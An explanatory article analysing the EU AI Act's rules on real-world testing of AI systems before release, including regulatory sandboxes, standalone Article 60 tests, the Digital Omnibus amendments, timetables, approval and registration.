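# Testing AI systems in real-world conditions before market release: the rules and what they can detect

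## What counts as testing, and what counts as release

Testing in real-world conditions is the temporary trial of an AI system outside a laboratory, usually on real people, before its developer releases it. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 has the fullest rules on such trials. Under the Act, as under older EU product-safety law, whoever makes a risky product must show that it meets certain requirements before selling it.

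A developer needs to try an AI system on real people to find out whether it meets the law's requirements, but those requirements exist to protect the same people. EU lawmakers addressed this conflict by defining a class of tests that do not count as release and attaching conditions to them.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

Most duties under the Act fall on the provider, which is the person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A firm that writes software to sort job applications is a provider, and an employer that uses the software to fill a vacancy is a deployer. The rules on testing also use the term "prospective providers" for those who have not yet released anything.

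The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. One is to have a use listed in Annex III to the Act, which covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Software that filters job applicants is a standard example, also used in legal scholar Deirdre Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). Some systems in these areas are not classified as high-risk because they pose no significant risk. A provider relying on this exception must put its reasons in writing and explain why the system does not profile people, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

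An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex I, a list of EU product laws. This applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or is itself such a product, and the product must be assessed by a third party. Annex I has two sections, and the difference matters for testing. Section A includes the law on medical devices, so software that looks for tumours in scans would normally belong there, and its maker has to follow both the AI Act and the medical-device law. Section B includes machinery, such as an industrial press with an AI system that stops it when a hand comes too close. Very little of the AI Act applies directly to Section B products, but its requirements will eventually be written into the laws that cover them. Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it. Lawyers call this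 amending law the Digital Omnibus on AI, or the Omnibus for short.

In both cases, much depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives providers limited control over their own classification. In its non-binding draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service has no effect if the provider's marketing promotes them.

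The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern its training data, document the system, make human oversight possible and ensure that the system is accurate and secure. Before release, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. In law, release means placing the system on the market, which is the first time anyone supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Putting a system into service has the same consequences. This means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself. A bank that builds a system to filter job applicants therefore releases it when its own personnel office starts using it.

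It is unclear what counts as "commercial activity". Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, warn that a researcher who uploads a system to a public code repository may have placed it on the market. Under the Commission's general guidance on product law, whether an activity is commercial depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies products and with what intentions, and a hobbyist's occasional gift does not count. Wernick and Meding favour a broad reading that covers professional activity in general, with good reason, because many Annex III uses belong to public bodies and a narrow reading would defeat much of the Act's purpose. But the broad reading leaves a university laboratory unsure whether publishing a system counts as releasing it.

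### Between the laboratory and the market

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the AI Act. A company can try out a hiring filter on invented applications for years without any obligations under the Act, though it must still obey other EU law, such as the rules on personal data. The last sentence of Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, so the Act applies once the company tests the filter on real applicants, even if nobody has bought the product.

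The definition of such testing is in Article 3(57), which the law firm Osborne Clarke reprints in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Taken apart, it has four elements and a legal effect:

1. The testing is temporary.
2. It is testing of an AI system for its intended purpose.
3. It happens outside a laboratory or other simulated environment.
4. Its aim is to gather reliable and robust data, and to assess and verify that the system conforms with the Act.
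5. It does not count as placing on the market or putting into service, provided that it meets all the conditions of Article 57 (on sandboxes) or Article 60 (on tests outside them).

The first element, that testing must be temporary, rules out an open-ended pilot that turns into the product. How long the testing may last depends on which of the two articles the provider relies on.

The second condition, that the test be for the system's intended purpose, is more restrictive than it looks. Trying a hiring filter on real vacancies meets it. Observing how people abuse the filter is much harder to fit in, because the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose. That term also covers misuse that results from a system's interaction with other AI systems. A test can therefore meet the definition and still leave out much of what will happen to the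 system after release.

The third element separates real-world testing from ordinary development. A mock office with actors playing the applicants is a simulation. Running last year's applications through the filter on the developer's own computers would presumably also count as laboratory work, because no applicant's chances depend on the result. The definition does not make clear how to classify mixed cases, such as a filter that scores live applications without showing the recruiter the scores.

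The fourth element is the trial's purpose, which has two parts joined by "and", so read literally, both must be met. One part is that the trial must help show whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A trial meant only to find out whether employers will pay for the filter would therefore not count as a real-world test, however careful and brief it was.

Providers want the legal effect in the fifth line, but it applies only if the test meets "all" the conditions. If a firm runs a standalone test and fails to register it, the firm loses that protection. On a literal reading, it has then released a high-risk system and has every duty that goes with release.

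The Omnibus created a new Article 60a for tests of Section B products such as machinery, but lawmakers did not add it to the definition in Article 3(57), which still mentions only Articles 57 and 60. A firm testing an AI-controlled machine under Article 60a therefore cannot rely on the definition's wording for protection. This probably does little harm, since the AI Act's duties on release do not apply directly to Section B products.

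### Two routes to a lawful test

One route is the regulatory sandbox, a controlled framework in which a developer builds and tries out a system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. Providers and prospective providers of innovative AI systems may apply, whether or not the system is high-risk. Section B products qualify only to the extent that their sectoral laws already include the AI Act's requirements. Testing on real people is optional in a sandbox, and many projects may never reach that stage. The provider gets advice, protection from administrative fines under the AI Act if it acts in good faith, and an exit report that may speed up its later conformity assessment. However, its system is not presumed to conform, and the provider must still comply with other laws. Ahern suspects that these two limits will put some providers off.

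The other route is a standalone test under Article 60, outside any sandbox. It is open only to high-risk systems in Annex III or, since the Omnibus, in Section A of Annex I, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows. For Section B products, each member state decides whether to allow such tests. The provider needs official approval of a testing plan and, usually, the consent of the people who take part. The provider, alone or with a deployer, may then test an unfinished system on real people before any conformity assessment. In the preamble passage reproduced as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, lawmakers said this route was meant to speed up development and release.

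The sandbox idea comes from British finance. Ahern traces it to Mark Walport, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, worked out the details in its November 2015 report to the Treasury, *Regulatory sandbox*, which describes a "safe space" for trying out products without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences. The sandbox opened in June 2016 and supported 50 firms from 146 applications in its first two rounds, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. In April 2021 the European Commission included sandboxes in its proposal for the AI Act, and in 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the option of testing on a sample of users. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Omnibus, dated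 8 July 2026, followed on 27 July 2026 and widened the scope for testing outside sandboxes.

### Tests from 2026, duties from 2027

The Omnibus also changed the timetable. Under the original plan, standalone tests, national sandboxes and the duties on Annex III systems would all have started on the same day.

| What starts | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone tests under Article 60 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
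| A working sandbox in or shared by every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* lists Article 60 as applicable since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a provider can now seek approval to test a "high-risk" system before that rule applies.

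In December 2026, the firm with the hiring filter could run a standalone test. It would have to write a plan, wait for approval, register the test, obtain consent and stop after six months, or twelve with an extension. The test would not count as release, so it would not trigger the duties that come with releasing a high-risk system, but those duties will not yet apply anyway. The firm could instead sell the filter to any employer, for use on any number of applicants, without asking a market surveillance authority first. Whether the same trial needs approval therefore depends on whether the firm calls it a test or a launch. For Annex III systems, this will be the case for sixteen months from August 2026.

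A firm that tests before release can also miss out on an exemption. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system released before the duties start is exempt from the Act's high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The European Union's lawmakers explain in a recital to the Omnibus that once a provider has lawfully released a single unit, it may go on selling others of the same type and model without additional obligations. A real-world test cannot secure this exemption because it does not count as release. A twelve-month test that begins after 2 December 2026 will end after the duties on Annex III systems have started. The firm that ran it must then meet all of them, while a competitor that skipped the test and released before they started is exempt until it significantly changes its system's design.

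The British sandbox let firms do something that was otherwise illegal. Ferguson (2016), in *FCA's regulation and innovation presentation*, pointed out that a firm commits a criminal offence if it provides financial services without authorisation, and the sandbox offered such firms a restricted authorisation. By contrast, until December 2027, a standalone test mostly gives a maker of hiring software permission to do things it may already do without permission.

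This argument has little force for medical devices, since their makers must satisfy medical-device law before selling them, whatever the AI Act's timetable. The hiring firm would also still have legal duties if it released early. The Act's original bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* lists transparency obligations that generally apply from 2 August 2026. Data-protection law applies throughout. The exemption may also be short-lived, because AI products change often and a significant redesign after the deadline ends it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. A provider that expects to face the full duties eventually therefore has some reason to collect evidence early.

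There is also a little evidence that providers will accept supervision before the law requires it. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, written for the European Parliament's research service, reports that Spain opened a sandbox in 2025 and began hosting twelve high-risk systems. None of the high-risk duties applied at the time. Ahern suggests that one motive may be the fear of missing a risk that an authority later judges to have been foreseeable. But twelve systems are not many, and their providers were attracted by a sandbox, where the regulator gives advice. A firm that runs a standalone test is subject to the same regulator's approval and inspections but gets much less help, so the weak incentive to accept supervision matters most there.

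## Regulatory sandboxes, from application to exit report

The basic rules on sandboxes are in Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act. Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. Article 58 requires the Commission to set the procedure in an implementing regulation, a binding set of detailed rules. Article 59 covers the reuse of personal data.

As of early December 2026, the procedure seems to exist only as a draft. The European Commission's draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), has ten articles and a cover notice that it contains only the preliminary views of Commission staff. The call for feedback, *Regulatory Sandboxes*, was open to the public until 13 January 2026. The Commission had not adopted a final version by 1 April, according to Marcelin, and there has been no sign of one since.

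The Commission could hardly adopt the draft unchanged. Its recitals still say sandboxes must exist by 2 August 2026, a deadline the Omnibus postponed by a year. The Omnibus also gave the Commission a new subject to regulate, the governance of sandboxes, which includes the role of data protection authorities and coordination between countries (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 58*). The draft has only a few lines on either of these topics.

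The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sent the Commission formal comments on the draft common rules in March 2026. The rules are meant for all sandboxes under Article 57 (EDPS, 2026). The Supervisor therefore has a stake in the rules as well as advising on them, because Article 57(3) allows it to run a sandbox for EU institutions. It had earlier given opinions on the AI Act in 2021 and on the Omnibus in January 2026, both jointly with the board of national data protection authorities. The Commission has to consult the Supervisor but need not follow its advice.

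### Getting in

Suppose the firm with the hiring filter wants to join a sandbox. Under the draft, it is eligible if it is the provider or prospective provider of the filter and has not yet released it. A filter already on sale can also qualify if the firm is about to modify it substantially. The firm may apply with an employer, and in practice it would probably have to, since it needs real vacancies to test on.

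Small and medium-sized enterprises get priority and take part for free, unless their project causes exceptional costs. An authority may charge larger companies a fee in proportion to its own costs. Companies with no office in the EU must pay a fee and appoint a representative who answers for them.

An authority can turn down an eligible project. When it chooses, it has to consider at least five things:

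- whether the firm needs a sandbox because of regulatory or practical difficulties
- how much regulators could learn from the project, and how widely the lessons would apply
- how far it serves the public interest and EU policy
- how mature and economically viable it is
- how innovative the system is, in its technology or its use

None of these criteria concerns how dangerous the system might be or how many people it will eventually affect. An authority that follows the list will tend to favour projects that raise an interesting legal question. A conventional hiring filter about to screen a million applicants would do badly on novelty and on lessons for regulators, though testing it on real people might reveal more that matters than testing a novel system with forty users. The criteria are defensible for a scheme whose main aim is to settle legal doubts, which is how the European Commission's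 staff describe it in the recitals. Authorities may also add their own criteria, but a provider's presence in a sandbox is still weak evidence that an authority thought its system especially risky.

The authority has three months to decide, and a rejected firm can appeal under national law.

### The sandbox plan

The authority and the firm must then agree a sandbox plan "without undue delay", but the draft sets no deadline, so a cautious applicant should allow at least three months before any work starts. The plan states the end date, the aims of the project, the legal requirements it will examine and whether the system processes personal data. It also covers safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents, where the likely risks call for them.

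For the hiring filter, the plan might cover the Act's requirements on training data and human oversight. The firm could spend four months running the filter on old applications and five more using it on live applications at one employer. If the firm tests on live applications, its real-world testing plan becomes part of the sandbox plan. The Omnibus put this rule into the Act to simplify the procedure, according to a recital. The firm must still get the applicants' consent, as in a standalone test. Once the project starts, neither side can change the plan without the other's agreement.

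The draft contains no maximum duration. A firm's time in the sandbox must be "proportionate", and the authority has to take three matters into account:

1. its own capacity, resources and priorities
2. whether the project covers all or only some aspects of the conformity assessment, or other obligations under the Act
3. the complexity, scale and specific needs of the project

The two sides can agree to extend the project if they have a good reason and do so no later than 30 days before it is due to end. The draft does not limit the length or number of extensions, so in theory a project could run for years. A real-world test inside the sandbox has the same six-month limit as a standalone one, but the authority may waive it. The authority can also suspend a project if serious risks emerge that nobody can mitigate.

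The authority's own capacity is first on the list and may well be the deciding factor in practice. Nothing on the list directly concerns how long a fault would take to appear. Suppose the hiring firm suspects that recruiters check the filter's scores carefully only in the first months. It could argue that its project has a specific need for a long trial, but the officials may have other applicants waiting.

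### The papers at the end

When the project ends, the authority evaluates it against the aims in the plan and produces a written proof and a longer exit report. The written proof records which activities the firm completed successfully, which legal requirements they covered and whether the firm finished the project. It is intended for market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that member states appoint to assess products. The exit report, due within two months, adds the main regulatory questions, how the parties resolved them, lessons for similar cases and a record of any serious incidents.

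These documents need not state how many people the firm tested its system on or how long the test lasted. An exit report could therefore list two serious incidents without showing whether they occurred among two hundred applicants or two hundred thousand. A report with no incidents is even harder to interpret. An authority could presumably add the figures, and the testing plan should at least contain the intended ones. Requiring the actual figures in the final regulation would be an easy improvement.

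The authority may publish the full exit report only if the participant agrees. A firm whose filter performed badly has a reason to refuse, so the published reports will probably make results look better than they are overall. Under Article 57(8), even the Commission needs the firm's agreement to see the full report. The authority can reduce the problem by publishing key findings without confidential information, which it may do even if the firm objects.

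After the firm leaves the sandbox, the authority may follow up on a voluntary basis, but only to assess whether the sandbox worked, learn how to encourage innovation and the uptake of AI, and gather material for its annual report. Market surveillance authorities are responsible for finding out whether the system later harmed anyone, and they can ask the sandbox's officials for further information about it.

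### Fines, damages and personal data

Article 57(12) provides the best-known benefit of a sandbox, which is protection from fines. If the firm keeps to the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may impose an administrative fine on it for infringing the AI Act. The protection can extend to other laws, but only if the authority responsible for the law was actively involved in the supervision and gave guidance on how to comply.

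For the hiring firm, the extension to other laws currently matters more than the basic protection. The Act's duties on hiring systems do not apply until December 2027, so the firm can infringe little of it yet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies in full, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A well-advised firm would therefore want the data protection authority involved from the first day. Under the amended Article 57(10), the sandbox authority must involve it anyway when a system processes personal data.

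The firm remains liable for damage. If the filter rejects an applicant because of ethnic origin, the applicant can still sue under discrimination law. The firm must also comply on its own with any EU law that no authority supervises in the sandbox.

Completing a project does not count as approval to release the system and creates no presumption that it conforms, as the European Commission's staff state in the recitals. Under Article 57(7), market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take the written proof and exit report "positively into account" to speed up the conformity assessment. How much this helps depends on who carries out the assessment. The maker of tumour-detection software usually needs a notified body, and a record of work already done under an authority's supervision could save time. The hiring firm assesses its own system, so the written proof is mostly something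 it can show an inspector later. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can currently involve a notified body, as the European Union's lawmakers confirm in a recital to the Omnibus.

Article 59 is also of more use to the medical firm. Data protection law normally restricts the use of personal data for a purpose other than the one for which somebody collected it. In a sandbox, a developer may reuse lawfully collected data to develop, train and test a system that serves a substantial public interest in one of five areas:

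- public safety and health
- the environment and climate
- sustainable energy
- the safety and resilience of transport and critical infrastructure
- public administration and services

Scans that a hospital took to treat patients could thus help train software that finds tumours, but commercial hiring is not on the list.

The developer must satisfy many conditions. The data must be necessary for meeting the Act's requirements on high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate for that purpose. The developer must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete them at the end. Most importantly, the processing must not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people the data describe. The medical firm may run its software on last year's scans under Article 59, but once a doctor uses the result to decide on a patient's treatment, the firm needs another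 legal basis for processing that patient's data. Article 59 therefore makes it easier to prepare a system for a real-world test, but it does not cover the part of the test in which the system affects people.

### A sandbox for systems under the AI Office

The Omnibus gave the AI Office, a department of the Commission, exclusive responsibility for supervising two groups of AI systems. The first consists of systems built on a general-purpose AI model (one able to do many different tasks), where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second consists of systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. A new Article 57(3a) allows the AI Office to set up a sandbox for both groups.

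Companies that build similar software can therefore end up with different supervisors:

| System | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Hiring filter built on another company's general-purpose model | National authority |
| Hiring filter made by the developer of the general-purpose model underneath | AI Office |
| Hiring filter built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Tumour-detection software made by the developer of the general-purpose model underneath | National authority, because medical devices are an exception |

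Other exceptions for systems built on a company's own model include those used in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

The final text of the Omnibus sets no start date for this sandbox, and it allows but does not require the AI Office to establish one. Before the Omnibus became law, the law firm CMS expected the AI Office to operate the sandbox "from 2028 onwards". Digital Policy Alert lists the Omnibus's changes on access to sandboxes as applicable since 2 August 2026, so the legal power to establish it already exists.

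The delay matters because companies in this group may have no other sandbox open to them. Under Article 57(3a), member states may still run sandboxes "for AI systems under their supervision", which seems to exclude systems that the AI Office alone supervises. If that reading is right, the developers of the most widely used chatbots cannot currently enter any AI Act sandbox with products built on their own models. The Commission's draft procedure does not help either, because the AI Office's sandbox is not among those to which the rules "fully apply" under its second paragraph.

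When granting access, the AI Office must give priority to small and medium-sized companies and to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". Few companies of that size train their own general-purpose models, and most services that count as very large platforms belong to much larger companies, so the priority rule may benefit few companies.

### How many sandboxes there are

Spain's sandbox, run by the national AI supervision agency AESIA, remains the main example in practice, with its twelve high-risk systems. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a European Parliament count of preparations in August 2025:

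| State of preparation, August 2025 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Sandbox running | 1 |
| Actively setting one up | 5 |
| Intention declared | 4 |
| No plans communicated | 16 |

The figures add up to 26, although the EU has 27 members. They are also well over a year old, and no later count seems to be available. Some of the sixteen countries may have made progress since, or may have had plans at the time that they hadn't disclosed. Even so, less than a year before the original deadline, most countries had nothing to report. Shaping Tomorrow concludes that the programme is quietly stalling.

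Lawmakers responded by moving the deadline to 2 August 2027. For systems listed in Annex III, the high-risk duties start only four months later, on 2 December. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and the hiring firm applies that day, the authority may take until 2 November to answer. The firm would then have one month left, which is not realistically enough to finish a sandbox project meant to help it understand those duties. It can still use the sandbox after the duties start, but in the meantime it must keep the filter off the market or comply without the authority's help.

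Even if all 27 countries had a sandbox the size of Spain's, together they would hold only 324 systems at a time. That might be enough to learn how the law works in typical cases, but not to make sandboxes a normal stage in the development of high-risk AI.

The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December that EU governments had agreed in the Council on a recommendation setting out common principles for sandboxes of all kinds. Under the recommendation, governments should set clear conditions for taking part, make cross-border sandboxes easier and have procedures for ending experiments that fail or could cause harm. It also gives guidance on collecting and analysing the results.

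The Commission's September proposal will probably change little for AI sandboxes. It is not binding, and it is aimed at areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to the press release reprinted in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026). It also reflects a more generous idea of a sandbox, in which authorities may temporarily exempt a firm from legal requirements. The AI Act's sandboxes offer relief from fines and, in Article 59, a special rule on data, but no general power to set the law aside. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as more than administrative coordination and calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The proposal could matter for AI in the long run if officials who run sandboxes in energy or transport get used to comparing results across borders.

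### Are sandboxes worth the trouble?

Supporters' first argument is that sandboxes give firms legal certainty. Many of the Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to turn these requirements into criteria an engineer can check, but the standards are late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated on 21 October 2026, reports that a standard on quality management had come out that month and the others were still in development. Until they are published, a firm that wants to know how accurate its hiring filter must be probably has no better option than to ask the authority that may later inspect it.

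The authority has no standards to consult either, so its guidance may be sensible and still differ from the standard that appears a year later. Participants who followed the guidance in good faith are safe from fines in the sandbox, but they may have to redo the work before they release anything, so the sandbox gives them only limited certainty.

The other main argument for sandboxes is regulatory learning. Officials who have watched a dozen hiring systems being built should write better guidance than officials who have only read about them. However, *Testbed Europe* (2026), published on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, argues that treating the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation makes the regulatory environment less stable. If authorities keep learning, they will keep changing their minds, which makes it harder to give firms the certainty that the scheme also promises.

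I don't think this objection goes very far against sandboxes in particular.

 

The Omnibus changed the rules on high-risk systems before most of them had taken effect, for reasons unrelated to sandbox results. If the rules are going to change anyway, it is better for officials to change them after watching real projects. The objection applies more strongly to how the results are shared. When exit reports stay confidential, firms in a sandbox learn the authority's current views, while their competitors learn them later or not at all.

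Capacity is a more serious worry. Marcelin notes that, without an implementing regulation, each country has had to design its own sandbox and recruit and train its own staff, and that some authorities may have far more resources than others. Ahern also treats capacity as one of the main challenges, alongside coordination and attractiveness to providers. The usual reply is that countries can share resources. They can meet their obligation through a joint sandbox, the Commission can give technical support, and under the draft, authorities must draw on existing EU-funded testing facilities and innovation hubs. Sharing should help small countries most, since they would otherwise need a full team for a handful of projects. It does less to ease the shortage of people who understand both the law and the technology, because the sandboxes would all be recruiting them at once.

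Marcelin also warns that providers might deliberately choose the less strict sandboxes. The draft seems to allow this, since "any interested provider" may apply and a small company gets priority if it has an office or branch anywhere in the EU. But a lenient authority has little to offer beyond undemanding guidance, with protection from fines for following it, and perhaps a longer test on real people. It cannot certify the system, and its written proof does not bind an inspector in another country. The longer test deserves the most attention, because the people in it would bear the risk of the authority's leniency. Unlike common selection criteria, a common minimum for safeguards in real-world tests would prevent such leniency.

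Some firms may see little reason to join a sandbox. Ahern suspects that the absence of a presumption of conformity will deter some providers, and joining also means showing an unfinished product to a regulator. Sandboxes do offer free advice to small firms and protection from fines, and Spain's attracted twelve participants. But as the only EU country with a working sandbox, Spain could draw on the keenest firms, and the other twenty-six may find recruitment harder. The incentive to join should grow after December 2027, when providers of Annex III systems will face duties and fines. Until then, sandboxes have most to offer firms with a difficult data-protection problem and firms that will have to convince a notified body anyway, such as the maker of tumour-detection software.

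## Tests outside a sandbox: the plan, approval and registration

A firm that cannot or does not want to join a sandbox can ask for a standalone test under Article 60. Suppose the hiring firm's filter ranks CVs from most to least promising, and the firm wants to try it on real vacancies at three employers: a supermarket chain and an insurer in Ireland, and a logistics company in Italy. Recruiters will see the ranking before they decide whom to interview.

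### Who may test, and when

Only a provider or prospective provider may run a standalone test. The employers can join as partners, but none of them could start one alone unless it was also the tool's provider. A university or trade union that wanted to try somebody else's unreleased tool on real applicants would need the provider's cooperation.

The system must also be high-risk. CV ranking easily qualifies, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) lists employment among the areas open to such tests. A provider that claims its Annex III system poses no significant risk would presumably also be claiming that Article 60 does not apply to it.

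The firm can run the test at any time before release, but not once it has sold the tool to one employer. Giving the tool to the three employers free of charge with "beta" on the login page would not avoid this limit, because free supply can also count as release and, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, the label does not determine whether a tool has been released.

The Omnibus made a small change here that could matter to some firms. The test must now come before the release "of the high-risk AI system", whereas the old wording, shown beside the new on artificialintelligenceact.eu, was only "of the AI system". For example, a company that already sells software for sorting insurance claims might want to test it on job applications. Under the old wording, an authority might have objected that the system was already on the market, but the company can now reply that the high-risk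 version is not.

The Act's prohibitions still apply during a test. Article 60 does not require an ethical review, but the firm must undergo any review that other EU or national law requires. A commercial trial at three employers may well not need one.

### The testing plan

The firm begins by writing a real-world testing plan. The Commission must specify the plan's detailed elements in an implementing act, but there is no sign that it had adopted or drafted one by early December 2026. A Portuguese government list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, records the act as mandatory but gives no date. The act does not seem to have been urgent, since MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* reports that the Commission's priorities for 2026 were procedural rules for general-purpose models, sandboxes and the AI Office's market surveillance role.

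The Omnibus abolished several of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts, because lawmakers wanted common conditions only where they were "strictly necessary". They kept the power in Article 60, so the Commission still has to adopt an implementing act, but the article sets no deadline.

Nothing in Article 60 makes testing wait for the missing act. In the meantime, providers have the one-sentence definition of a testing plan in Article 3(53), the conditions in Article 60 and whatever advice the authority will give them. Under the definition, the plan describes the test's objectives, methodology, scope (in place, population and time), monitoring, organisation and conduct. For the CV tool, it might look like this:

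| Element | What the firm might write | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Find out how accurate the rankings are and whether older applicants do worse | How many of the Act's requirements a test must cover |
| Methodology | Recruiters use the tool for half the vacancies and work without it for the rest | Whether to have a comparison group, and what error rate counts as failure |
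| Place | Two employers in Ireland, one in Italy | Any limit on employers or countries |
| Population | About 3,000 adults who apply for shop, warehouse and office jobs and consent to take part | Any minimum or maximum number, and how closely they must resemble later applicants |
| Time | Four months, within the six-month limit | How to show that four months are necessary |
| Monitoring | A weekly comparison of interview rates by age and sex | How often to look, and which result should end the test |
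| Organisation and conduct | Named, qualified staff at the firm and at each employer | Whether anyone independent analyses the results |

The most important gap in the rules is that they set no minimum or maximum number of subjects. A plan that describes its population should include a figure, but the firm could propose thirty applicants or three hundred thousand.

An authority that thinks thirty people are too few can cite the definition of a real-world test, under which the test must aim at "reliable and robust data". If 2% of applicants belong to a particular minority, a test on thirty people will include 0.6 of them on average, too few to show whether the tool treats that minority fairly.

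A test may last no longer than its objectives require, but no matching rule limits the number of people it may involve to what those objectives require. The omission is strange in a law meant to protect the subjects, since doubling the number of applicants exposes as many more people to a bad ranking as doubling the duration does. It also makes it harder for the authority to object to a test on three hundred thousand applicants, although it could still refuse under its general discretion.

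Article 60 also has no procedure for changing a plan after approval. If a fourth employer asked to join in the second month, a cautious firm would submit the plan again, because the authority approved a test at three employers.

### Approval, or thirty days of silence

The firm submits its plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. For a test with employers in two countries, it has to submit the plan to both authorities. There is no lead authority, so Ireland might approve the test while Italy refuses it.

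In some countries there may be no authority to submit a plan to. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several had still not done so in summer 2026. It lists eight countries that had notified the Commission of a single point of contact, including Ireland and Italy, and three of those notifications depended on a final national decision. More countries may have designated authorities since then.

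The authority must approve both the test and the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, both count as approved. But where national law "does not provide for a tacit approval", the firm needs explicit authorisation.

That last clause is unclear when a country's law doesn't mention tacit approval. It could mean that the authority's silence counts as approval unless national law excludes this, which fits Article 60's placement of the 30-day rule first, as the normal case. Read literally, though, a law that doesn't mention tacit approval does not provide for it, so the firm must wait for written approval. A firm that guesses wrong has a lot to lose, because a test without valid approval is no longer protected from counting as release. The firm should ask the authority beforehand which reading applies.

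If the firm submits its plan on Monday 11 January 2027, the thirtieth day is 10 February, which gives the officials about 22 working days. That is long enough to read the plan, check that the system belongs in a permitted category, examine the draft consent form and ask the data protection authority for its view. An official with access to the tool could also take a few days at most to feed it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the ranks.

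Article 60 does not require the firm to hand over the tool, its technical documentation or its laboratory results with the plan. The authority has to ask for them, and it is unclear whether a letter asking questions counts as an "answer" that stops the 30 days from running out. Article 60 also gives no criteria for approval beyond its own conditions, several of which nobody can verify in advance. The authority is largely approving promises, because when the official reads the plan, no applicant has yet consented and no recruiter has yet overseen the test.

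Staffing probably matters more than the 30 days. The EU unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities have a different job, but a small country may have only a handful of people to supervise everything in Annex III, and they will have to divide their time between reading testing plans and investigating complaints.

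For some firms, it is unclear which authority's silence counts as approval. If the CV tool's maker also developed the general-purpose model underneath, the AI Office alone supervises the tool. Yet Article 60 refers to the authority "in the Member State" where the test takes place. When lawmakers let the AI Office run a sandbox, they added a sentence replacing references to national authorities with references to the Office, but they added nothing similar to Article 60. A recital gives the Office the same role as a market surveillance authority, which suggests that the Office should approve such tests. A firm in this position would do well to write to both the Office and the national authority.

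Tacit approval is defensible, because a small firm cannot keep three employers waiting indefinitely and an authority that missed the deadline can still inspect the test and stop it. But silence gives the firm the same legal protection as a careful review, so the most overstretched authorities will approve tests with the least scrutiny. Lawmakers could have kept the deadline but ruled out tacit approval for the tests most likely to do harm. They did not, so a test of software on criminal suspects can be approved by silence, just as a test of a CV tool can.

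### Registration

Before the test starts, the firm must register it in an EU database. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* reproduces the items it has to enter and keep up to date:

1. an EU-wide identification number for the test
2. the names and contact details of the provider and the deployers involved
3. a brief description of the system and its intended purpose
4. a summary of the plan's main characteristics
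5. information on any suspension or termination of the test

The list does not include incidents, results or the number of people who took part. An entry also does not have to show whether the authority approved the test or did not answer.

Only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can see these items unless the provider agrees to publication, under Article 71(4) as given on the European Commission's *Article 71* page. By contrast, most entries for released systems are public. Under Article 61, the supermarket's applicants must receive the test's identification number when the firm asks for their consent, but they cannot look it up unless the provider has agreed to publication.

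Some secrecy is understandable, because a public description of an unreleased product would help competitors. It is harder to justify hiding the mere fact that a named employer is testing a ranking tool on applicants. To find out how many such tests are under way, a journalist or researcher would have to ask each authority.

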